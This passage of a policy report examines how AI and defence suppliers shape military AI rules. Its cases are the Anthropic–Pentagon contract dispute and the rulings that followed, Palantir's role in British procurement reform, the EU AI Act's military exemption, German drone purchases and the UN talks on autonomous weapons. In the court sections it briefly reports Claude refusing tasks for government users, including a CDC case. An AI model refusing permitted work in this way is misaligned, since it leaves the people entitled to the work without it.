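Michael argued in his memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and became hostile in the press. The two sides were in effect proposing different definitions of risk.

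| Part of the definition | Anthropic | The department |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | An unreliable model attacks the wrong target, or officials use it to monitor the population | A model fails or refuses to work during an operation |
| Whose harm? | Civilians, American troops and Americans under surveillance | American troops and the country they defend |
| What level is acceptable? | No fully autonomous weapons until models and oversight improve, and no mass surveillance of Americans | No supplier limits beyond the law |
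| Who must prove what? | Whoever wants to use Claude in such weapons must show that it is reliable enough | The supplier must show that the military can trust it |

The risk, as the department defines it, resembles the risk of delay, because in both cases troops go without a tool they need. But here a supplier causes the shortage rather than a slow official.

The department also said it didn't want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on what the military did at first.

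The supplier's limits might have restricted the military more later, because the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and Trump has ordered it to do so. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military do whatever the revised rules allow, whereas a limit in a contract stays until both parties agree to remove it. The underlying dispute was over who would decide on future uses.

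### Should a company have a say in military policy?

The department's best argument is that voters choose the president who commands the armed forces and can replace him, but they didn't elect Amodei. A general planning a lawful operation shouldn't have to work around the views of executives who won't answer for a defeat. A supplier with worse motives could also demand limits, perhaps to please a foreign investor. The objection doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and someone who supports both limits could still want Congress to impose them.

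Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, took this position in February, asking on X whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that technology companies that refuse to help the military risk having the government nationalise their technology. Both men's companies benefit if the Pentagon favours suppliers that set fewer conditions, although Palantir had been Anthropic's partner in supplying Claude.

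Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for an answer.

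Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell a service is different from commanding an army. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many others to choose from. If so, Anthropic could only make the department buy elsewhere, not veto an operation.

This reply is weaker if the army already depends on the product. The department allowed six months to replace Claude, and American forces were fighting at the time, so a sudden refusal could have done real harm. The reply would also fail if every company with a sufficiently capable model insisted on the same limits, because together they would have a veto that no single company had.

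Anthropic's expertise supports its limit on weapons much better than its limit on surveillance. The company knows how Claude fails, so officials should take its warning about weapons seriously even if they reject its right to decide. It has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance Americans should accept. But the argument that an elected government should decide is also less reassuring for surveillance, because a government that monitors its own population can intimidate the journalists and opponents who hold it to account.

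Congress could settle the democratic objection by writing both limits into law. The limits would then bind the department whichever model it bought, and voters could hold someone responsible for them. Until Congress does so, "any lawful use" lets the executive branch decide, except where the law already forbids a use.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Rita Lin (2026), a federal judge in California, suspended the ban on 26 March but left the department free to switch suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during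 a war.

The final rulings depended partly on a few words in two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Neither law mentions a supplier's contract terms.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic's limits on military use were promises in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining reason specific to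 Anthropic was that officials didn't trust the company.

Lin also looked at the two incidents behind that distrust. In one, she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The record didn't show why the executive asked, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic didn't object to that use. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's First Amendment right to free speech.

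The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the government could worry about what Anthropic does before delivery. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had encountered such refusals more than once. One refusal, also described in Lin's order, occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

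The majority held that such training counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever the company's motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

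The majority's point about training is reasonable, since a buyer can't find every refusal built into a model by inspecting it, and a test may miss one that appears only in battle. But every model provider shapes its models in training, so the argument applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and that the department's records contained no explanation of why this testing was insufficient.

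The courts could disagree about the definition because they were interpreting different laws. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and concluded that the company's refusal to accept a contract term caused the ban. Lin noted that the ban came a day after Amodei's public statement, and that Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk. The memo also lists the contract terms, so it offers some support for both readings.

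### A broad definition of a risky supplier

The Washington ruling reaches well beyond AI safety. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software company a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Startups sell subscription software that works similarly. The government is unlikely to use this power against suppliers it likes, so the ruling mostly gives officials wide discretion over whom to call a risk.

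The law requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In Anthropic's case, Lin found nothing in the department's records about which alternatives it had considered. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each use of Claude. It also treated his failure to follow the required procedure before the ban as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A supplier now has few grounds for challenging such a designation.

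Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban, including Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The narrower ban still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

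The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until it acts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and White House officials then discussed collaborating on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's August order, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. These dealings make it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage, though an agency might accept a supplier's model for defending networks and still not trust it in a weapon.

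### What rivals did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said its models would not conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract wording it released allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. The limit on weapons may therefore weaken if the department relaxes its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

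In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken over his customer, so his opinion should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI had also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and keep running its own safety systems. That could give OpenAI more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over the ones it delivered. The Pentagon accepted this, which suggests that it objected less to a supplier's technical power than to a supplier's claim to decide how its models may be used.

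The industry was less united behind the Pentagon than Luckey's and Karp's comments might suggest. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Technology trade associations told the California court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process.

Two defence startups reported a surge of interest after the dispute. Smack Technologies trains models to plan military operations, and EdgeRunner AI makes models that run on soldiers' own devices without an internet connection. Neither attributed all of the increase to the dispute. The military's demand for AI was already growing, and enquiries don't always lead to contracts. But the dispute helped their sales pitch, because a company that builds models only for the military can promise not to add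 limits designed for civilian users.

### When Microsoft's terms did bind

Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer five months before Anthropic's ban. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

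Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, so its terms may not have been its only reason for acting. The terms had been in force while the unit was storing the calls, but Microsoft enforced them only after journalists had reported on the programme.

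Microsoft ran the service, so it could switch it off. The Pentagon feared Anthropic might do the same, but Anthropic had delivered models that it couldn't monitor or disable. Microsoft was also acting against a foreign customer that had little power to punish it, while Anthropic was dealing with its own government, which could cut it off from other customers as well. According to estimates in court filings, the full ban could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

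These differences suggest that a supplier can enforce its limits when it controls the service, learns of a violation and can survive the customer's reaction. Anthropic met only the last condition. Its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the ban, and the D.C. Circuit mentioned this when it doubted the damage to the company's reputation. A similar refusal would be far more dangerous for a startup that depends on the Pentagon for most of its revenue.

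Two cases can't establish a rule, especially when both became famous. Suppliers may often win small limits in private negotiations, or give way before the disagreement becomes public. Neither case involved a defence startup. It is also uncertain whether the limits protected anyone, because the Pentagon found other model providers and sources told the Guardian that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

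Contract terms are also fragile because the company that wrote them can remove them, as OpenAI did with its ban on military uses. Civilians whom that ban might have protected had no vote on the change and no right to enforce the old wording.

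## Have suppliers shaped policy in Britain, Germany and the European Union?

The British government asked companies how it should buy military software and then carried out many of their proposals. In Germany and the European Union, trade associations, big technology companies and the governments themselves have shaped policy more than startups have. In all three places, suppliers have had more visible success in speeding up purchases than in changing the rules on how armed forces may use AI.

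### "The Need for Speed"

Britain's Ministry of Defence deals with its suppliers mainly through the Defence Industrial Joint Council. Markson (2024), in *MoD to set up defence industrial council*, reported that the new council would replace an older suppliers' forum and bring in technology firms, smaller companies, universities and trade unions. The Ministry of Defence's *First meeting of defence industry body to forge new partnership* lists members including BAE Systems, Airbus and Lockheed Martin's British arm, as well as Palantir, Helsing and the venture capital firm IQ Capital. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for the defence industry, co-chairs the council with the chief executive of BAE Systems.

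The council doesn't publish its records, but Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the newsletter Democracy for Sale, used freedom of information law to obtain papers from its first four meetings. They found that no university or civil society group had a seat. At the first meeting, in June 2025, a senior official promised an emphasis on procurement reform. At the second, in September, the ministry asked Palantir and five other members how it could buy software faster.

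In February 2026 Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, presented Pollard and several senior procurement officials with the answer, a 23-page report called "The Need for Speed". It criticised "too much paperwork" and "too many unessential veto points". It recommended lighter scrutiny of investments, more power for junior officials to approve deals, and allowing the ministry to expand proven contracts without new competitions.

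The report made 35 recommendations, and the ministry's director general for commercial matters and industry committed to pursuing them all. By 14 May the director general's briefing recorded "significant progress". The ministry had delivered many of the recommendations and rejected only one outright. Palantir's role became public only when the newsletter published the papers in October.

These papers are better evidence of influence than any lobbying total because the ministry recorded both what the companies proposed and how it responded. The companies' role also went beyond consultation, which would have ended with the presentation in February. In *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) concludes that Palantir, BAE Systems and other firms influenced the rules. That is fair for Palantir, which led the review,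 but the case against BAE Systems rests more on its general standing, including its joint chairmanship of the council that discussed the report. Joint authorship also makes it hard to tell which of the six members wanted which change.

The companies had less influence over the report's aim. The ministry asked how to buy software faster, so its officials had decided that slow purchasing was a problem before Palantir's team started writing. The same six members would have had to write a different report if the ministry had asked how to buy software that makes fewer mistakes.

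Some of the faster procedures also predate the council. Portal Obronny's *Brytyjska reforma zakupów obronnych* describes Commercial X, a scheme the ministry created in 2022 for contracts worth up to £50 million and lasting less than two years. Its staff use simplified approvals and may take greater risks. By March 2026 they had signed 850 contracts, taking an average of 31 days for each, 47 per cent less than comparable purchases took. The ministry has since divided its purchases into categories, each with its own procedures, including a category for digital technology and another for small companies. Those procedures resemble what Palantir's group wanted, but the ministry had made procurement reform a priority of its industrial strategy in the same month it asked the group for advice.

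Sue Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption, a British anti-corruption group, accepts that defence purchasing needs to be faster. She objects to asking suppliers how to do it, and warns that some recommendations favour established suppliers over newcomers. The clearest example is the proposal to expand contracts without competition. Palantir calls for more competition in the United States, where the Army once shut out its product. In Britain it already holds the contracts, so it gains when the ministry extends them, while a new startup with a better product may never get to bid.

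None of the recommendations that Amin and Geoghegan describe concerns testing or civilian harm, but they could still affect both, depending on which "veto points" disappear. Little is lost by removing a second check of the same invoice, but the changes could also remove the only official with a reason to ask whether the software can tell an ambulance from an army truck.

### The £240 million contract

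While the group was preparing its report, the ministry gave Palantir a new contract without competition. The contract is worth £240.6 million, according to the award notice, the Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), which is more than three times the value of Palantir's existing £75 million contract. It runs for three years from April 2026 and covers software for "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". A partnership the two sides had announced in September explicitly includes targeting systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

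Pollard gave Parliament two legal grounds for the award, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. British law lets a department skip competition when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons, or when changing supplier would leave it with incompatible systems. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), he said the decision reflected "the need to maintain continuity of critical Defence capabilities".

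The continuity argument is reasonable for software that officers use during operations. It also makes vendor lock-in a legal reason to avoid competition, so each contract a supplier wins makes its next one easier to justify.

Members of Parliament drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), they called that presence an "unacceptable point of weakness" and said other companies could supply similar software. Their report covers the whole public sector, and its main demand concerns a National Health Service contract, so it doesn't prove that another company could have met the military's needs.

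Another MP asked whether Palantir could shut its system down without the government's consent. Pollard replied, in an answer also published by Parallel Parliament, that the ministry keeps full control of its data and has contractual controls. Control of the data protects against theft or misuse, but the armed forces also need the software that analyses it. The Pentagon treated the same concern about Anthropic as grounds for a ban.

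The award came two months before Mosley presented his recommendations and relied on a law from 2023, so the review can't have caused it. The overlap is still a conflict of interest, because officials were asking a company how to loosen their rules while they were negotiating with it under those rules. Hawley wants the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to examine whether the ministry follows its own rules on such conflicts.

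John Healey, then defence secretary, told MPs that the decision was his and cited Palantir's "unique capabilities and track record", according to Taylor-Brown, in *'This Reeks'*. He denied that Peter Mandelson, Britain's former ambassador in Washington, had helped arrange it. Mandelson had owned part of a lobbying firm whose clients included Palantir, and he had attended a meeting between the prime minister and Palantir's chief executive in February 2025. The government and Palantir deny that they discussed a future contract at the meeting, but nobody released notes of it.

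Outsiders can't check much of this because the ministry missed its deadline for publishing the contract. The law gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or explain why they are withholding it. The ministry offered a redacted copy on request, which the law doesn't allow as a substitute, and later blamed an "admin error". Amin (2026) found in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the contract was still unpublished on 12 November. Palantir may not have received special treatment, since three in ten contracts under the same law remain unpublished.

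The ministry has also spent more on Palantir than its published contracts show. A Financial Times investigation, summarised in Delo.ua's *Минобороны Британии тайно заплатило компании Palantir на $240 млн больше официальных отчетов*, found that the ministry paid Palantir £282 million in the decade to March 2026, while the published contracts for that period came to £95.9 million. At least one classified contract explains part of the difference, and more than 80 per cent of the money went through deals without open competition. The ministry replied that it had recorded all the spending in official registers and that the law protects some details.

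### Anduril, Helsing and former officials

Anduril's British business is much smaller. In March 2025 the government announced a contract worth nearly £30 million for the company's British arm to supply attack drones to Ukraine. openDemocracy (2026) reported that the ministry has also selected Anduril as one of four firms to develop "wingman" drones, which accompany crewed aircraft. A full account of its contracts is hard to find. According to Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence*, a member of the House of Lords asked for one twice, and each time a different minister promised to write to her.

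There is little public evidence that Anduril has changed British policy. It received an early copy of the government's Strategic Defence Review, a plan for the armed forces published in June 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Strategic Defence Review* shows that BAE Systems, Boeing, Rheinmetall and many other established firms also received early copies. The companies got them on the day of the launch, and any company that influenced the review would have done so months earlier. The list of recipients therefore shows only which companies the ministry regards as important.

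People who move between the ministry and its suppliers may matter more. Barney Kistruck, the official who promised procurement reform at the council's first meeting, left the ministry in August 2025 and joined Palantir nine days later. He had worked on the defence review and the industrial strategy, according to Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026), which doesn't accuse him of wrongdoing. Palantir gained someone who knew how the ministry planned to change its purchasing. That knowledge would have been useful in leading the review, whether or not he took part in it.

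Helsing has also hired from the government. James Heappey, a former defence minister, applied to become its senior adviser 15 months after leaving office. Acoba, the committee that vetted such jobs at the time, assessed the risks in its *Advice Letter*. The ministry thought he had no commercial information that would give Helsing an unfair advantage. The committee was less sure, because he had met several AI companies as a minister. It also worried that his contacts could give Helsing unfair access to government.

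Prospect found that over three years the ministry reviewed 106 requests from lower-ranking officials to make similar moves and approved all of them, some with conditions. The ministry recorded no breaches of those conditions. Perhaps staff request only moves they expect to be approved, but with no refusals and no recorded breaches, the ministry is probably not checking very carefully.

Primes have had such ties for much longer. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) describes BAE Systems as almost a privately owned branch of the state, and compares the movement of staff between the two to an open-plan office rather than a revolving door. These comparisons reflect CAAT's opposition to the arms trade, but BAE Systems' chief executive does help to run the council, which gives a prime a more permanent position in British policy than any startup has.

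### British advice from outside the industry

In November 2026 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee also called for faster purchasing and "greater risk in procurement" in *Government must move at pace to be ready for military action*. Its members accepted that new equipment might not meet every specification at first. London Business News' *UK is 'not ready' for war* quotes them as saying that "speed can be more important than cost management", and that rules against waste had slowed purchases "without obviously reducing waste".

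The peers justified this mainly by the threat from Russia and the experience of Ukraine. Any committee that studies defence suppliers will hear from them, so its view isn't wholly independent of theirs. But the peers also asked the government to favour British companies, which would not help Palantir or Anduril. Ministry officials also have their own evidence. They say that a contract for a major platform takes about six years to agree, but that the same staff buy equipment for Ukraine far more quickly because they have fewer procedures to follow.

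In October 2026, ministers announced at a BAE Systems shipyard that overseas companies winning contracts worth more than £50 million may have to invest up to the full value of the contract in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence contracts to prioritise British jobs and skills* says they can do so by opening factories, hiring apprentices or sharing technology. Companies with factories in Britain have more to gain from the policy than an American software firm.

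In at least one case, suppliers' advice affected how Britain licenses arms exports. Before approving a licence, officials must consider whether the buyer might use the weapons to commit serious violations of the laws of war. During the recent conflict in the Middle East, companies told the Ministry of Defence that these approvals were delaying deliveries. Officials then sped up 37 of 47 licences, according to the ministry's *Early industry engagement increasing speed of Middle East support*. A faster decision can be just as careful if the delay came from a queue, but the ministry gave no sign of having measured anything except the time saved.

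The British government has also commissioned research from RAND Europe, a policy research institute that does not sell weapons. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, published in 2024, presents a framework that covers both the risks and the opportunities of military AI. It extends beyond individual weapons to wider effects, such as escalation between states and the spread of dangerous capabilities to armed groups. An official who uses the framework can treat slow adoption as a missed opportunity, but must weigh that loss against the dangers of the technology.

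RAND's researchers found more kinds of risk than Palantir's group, which is unsurprising because they were answering a broader question. They have interests too, because their institute depends heavily on government commissions. The suppliers' advice may have had more influence because it was easier to act on. An official can delegate an approval, mark the recommendation as done and report progress by May, but can do much less with a warning about escalation.

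### Who counts as an expert in Brussels?

The European Union has less authority over military AI than its members do, because its treaties leave national security to them. It can still influence military AI through research money, financial rules and the experts it consults. In *Constructing expertise* (2023), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss found that the EU treats a small group of technology company representatives as its experts on military AI. These representatives then shape regulation by giving formal advice and by informal means, which Bode and Huelss call the front door and the back door.

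Two bodies that the EU set up in 2018 help to explain the finding. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a group of 52 experts, including employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, to write ethical guidelines for AI. Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, convened a smaller Global Tech Panel, whose members included the president of Microsoft. The panel discussed autonomous weapons, among other subjects, but had no formal role in making law.

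Companies can also influence rules through their products, not only through advice. If several armies buy targeting software that lets an operator approve a recommendation by pressing a button, officials who later have to define human control may see pressing that button as its normal form, even if nobody ever decided that it was enough.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the expert group, was responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry representatives and others resisted the term "red lines". The published guidelines listed such weapons as a "critical concern" instead. Studies of influence usually lack evidence from a participant who saw both the draft and the result.

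He also lost the argument, and others who were there might remember it differently. The guidelines were voluntary, so a red line in them would not have stopped any government from buying a weapon. The companies involved were mostly civilian technology firms. Helsing didn't exist until 2021, and neither Palantir nor Anduril was a member.

### The AI Act's military exemption

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same product to a civilian police force has to follow the Act for that use.

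The exemption benefits every military supplier, but it appears to have come mainly from governments. The Commission left military AI out of its plans in a white paper of February 2020, a year before Helsing's founders started the company, and again in its draft law of April 2021. The member states then widened the exemption to cover national security, with France among its strongest supporters. Their legal argument was that the treaties reserve national security for them. They also had a political reason, since few governments want EU judges in Luxembourg to review their weapons.

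Suppliers may have encouraged governments in private, but governments needed little persuading to protect their own powers. As a result, the EU's definition of risk has a gap. The AI Act gives suppliers of systems that could wrongly reject a job applicant duties that begin before the sale, but it doesn't cover targeting systems that could wrongly identify the same person as a combatant, which are left to the laws of war and national rules.

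The EU has one binding restriction on autonomous weapons. A rule that lawmakers adopted in 2021 bars the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to strike people, except for work on defences against them. The rule limits only what the EU pays for, so it does not apply to weapons that companies develop with investors' money. This is a sizeable exception for startups that advertise their independence from public funding.

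### Simpler rules and "prohibited" weapons

In June 2025 the Commission proposed the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package intended to speed up rearmament. National authorities would have 60 days to decide on permits for defence projects such as factories. Governments could buy goods and services worth up to €900,000, about twice the existing limit, without following the EU's procedures for defence purchases. In both changes the Commission treats delay as the danger, and the changes apply equally to artillery shells and AI.

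The package also affects which weapons count as unacceptable to investors. EU rules for certain climate-related share indexes exclude companies involved in "controversial weapons", a term the rules do not define precisely. The Commission proposed replacing it with "prohibited weapons", limited to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons.

Replacing "controversial" with "prohibited" would make the rule easier to apply, because a fund manager would no longer have to guess whether a maker of military radios was controversial. But the rule could no longer cover weapons that many people object to before any treaty bans them, such as autonomous weapons. Funds could still avoid these voluntarily, though they could no longer cite the wording of the index rules as a reason. Nuclear weapons would also stay off the list.

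EU leaders asked for simpler defence rules in March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Europe's main defence trade association, whose members are mostly large, established manufacturers, had complained for years that ethical investment rules made it harder for them to raise money. Looser investment rules would also help startups, whose investors get money from pension funds and insurers, but large manufacturers and governments had been making the argument for longer.

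### Germany's joint position paper

The German defence ministry wrote a position paper on "software-defined defence" with three trade associations, BDSV (defence), BDLI (aerospace) and Bitkom (digital technology). Software-defined defence is the idea that a weapon's value depends increasingly on its software, and that engineers should be able to improve that software without replacing the vehicle or aircraft it runs on.

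Ukraine's experience supports the idea, because a drone that can't be updated may become useless once the enemy learns to jam it. But frequent updates complicate testing. If a trial takes three months and the supplier changes the target-recognition software every month, the version that passes is already three versions old. The ministry has to decide which updates need a new trial. Suppliers know best what they have changed, but they also have the most to lose from a long wait.

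Joint authorship makes influence almost impossible to measure, since readers can't tell whether the ministry persuaded the associations or the associations persuaded the ministry. The paper is more transparent than the British review, though, because everyone can see who signed it. The associations represent many kinds of company, including prime contractors such as Rheinmetall, a member of BDSV, and Airbus, a member of BDLI, so the paper isn't evidence that startups wrote German policy. Prime contractors also have good reason to support software upgrades for equipment they have already sold.

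### Helsing and the Bundestag

Helsing, which presents its AI as a way to protect democracies, has the strongest position of any startup in Germany. One of its founders, Gundbert Scherf, had worked on arms purchasing at the defence ministry. Helsing won its first major German work in 2023, when it joined Saab, a prime contractor, to provide AI for the Eurofighter combat aircraft's electronic warfare system, which detects and jams enemy radar. It has since started making its own drones and has supplied thousands of attack drones to Ukraine.

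German law gives parliament unusual control over such purchases. The defence ministry must submit any contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house. In February 2026 the committee approved first orders of attack drones from Helsing and Stark, another German startup, each worth roughly €270 million. It attached conditions, including a limit on follow-on orders. Some members also questioned the stake in Stark held by Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir.

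The committee's conditions gave lawmakers a say before the ministry became dependent on either supplier. Buying from two companies also helps, because each knows that the ministry can turn to the other. Britain's Parliament, by comparison, debated the Palantir contract after the government had awarded it. But a budget committee mostly examines money, so its members can cap an order without asking how often the drones pick the wrong target.

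German politicians took a position on autonomous weapons before Helsing had sold any drones. The parties that formed a government in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are wholly beyond human control. That position still allows a drone that loses contact with its operator after the operator has approved a target, so it restricts a startup much less than it may seem to.

### Three definitions compared

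The table shows how recent policies in Britain, Germany and the European Union answer the four questions in a risk definition, and who had the leading role.

| | Britain | European Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Late delivery; for some MPs, dependence on one supplier | Slow rearmament; the AI Act leaves out military AI | Equipment that can't be updated; weapons wholly beyond human control |
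| Whose harm? | British forces and the public they defend | Europeans whom weak armed forces could not protect | German and allied forces; taxpayers |
| What level is acceptable? | More commercial risk, and some unmet specifications at first | No general limit for military AI, but no EU research money for some autonomous weapons | No published error rate; parliament limits spending |
| Who must prove what? | The ministry must justify skipping a competition | Suppliers of high-risk civilian AI must show that it meets the rules | The ministry must persuade the budget committee to approve large contracts |
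| Who led? | The ministry, with Palantir leading the software review and BAE Systems helping to chair the council | Member states and the Commission, with big technology companies prominent in early expert groups | The ministry and trade associations |

Foreign civilians are missing from the second row, although the laws of war protect them in all three places and the EU's funding rule may help some of them. Britain also has an internal directive on AI safety, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which requires military teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. The ministry wrote it before the joint council first met. If officials apply it strictly, faster purchasing need not lead to weaker testing. How strictly they apply it will become clearer when an official responsible for safety under the directive asks for more time and a colleague has to decide whether the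 request counts as an unessential veto.

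## How much do companies shape international talks on military AI?

Companies are less visible in international talks on military AI than in Washington or London, and defence startups are less visible in the talks than big technology companies. The talks have produced no binding rules so far. This suits most suppliers, but the governments that opposed such rules had their own reasons.

States discuss military AI mainly in three forums. An expert group in Geneva works on autonomous weapons and could eventually draft a treaty. The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) cover all military uses of AI, but they end in voluntary statements. The United Nations General Assembly has begun its own discussions and can pass resolutions by majority vote, which put political pressure on states without binding them.

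### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

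The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair summarised the results the following week, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The members had agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human judgement and control, and on ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life so that people can understand its likely effects. All of this concerns the risk of use. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had forced through deletions and major changes at the last minute.

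By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In November the member states met to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

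The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The group could still produce a treaty, but a voluntary declaration would also fulfil its instructions.

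Companies have no obvious place in this process. When the chair thanked outside contributors to the group's work, he listed international organisations, civil society and academia, but not industry. A government can still include a supplier's engineer in its delegation, and it had a reason to do so because the group's instructions called for technological expertise. But the engineer would speak for the state, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had influenced the state's position.

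### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits partly to bring companies and researchers into the discussion. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted businesses among the roughly 2,000 delegates at the first summit, in The Hague. There, 57 states, including the United States and China, agreed on a Call to Action, according to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023).

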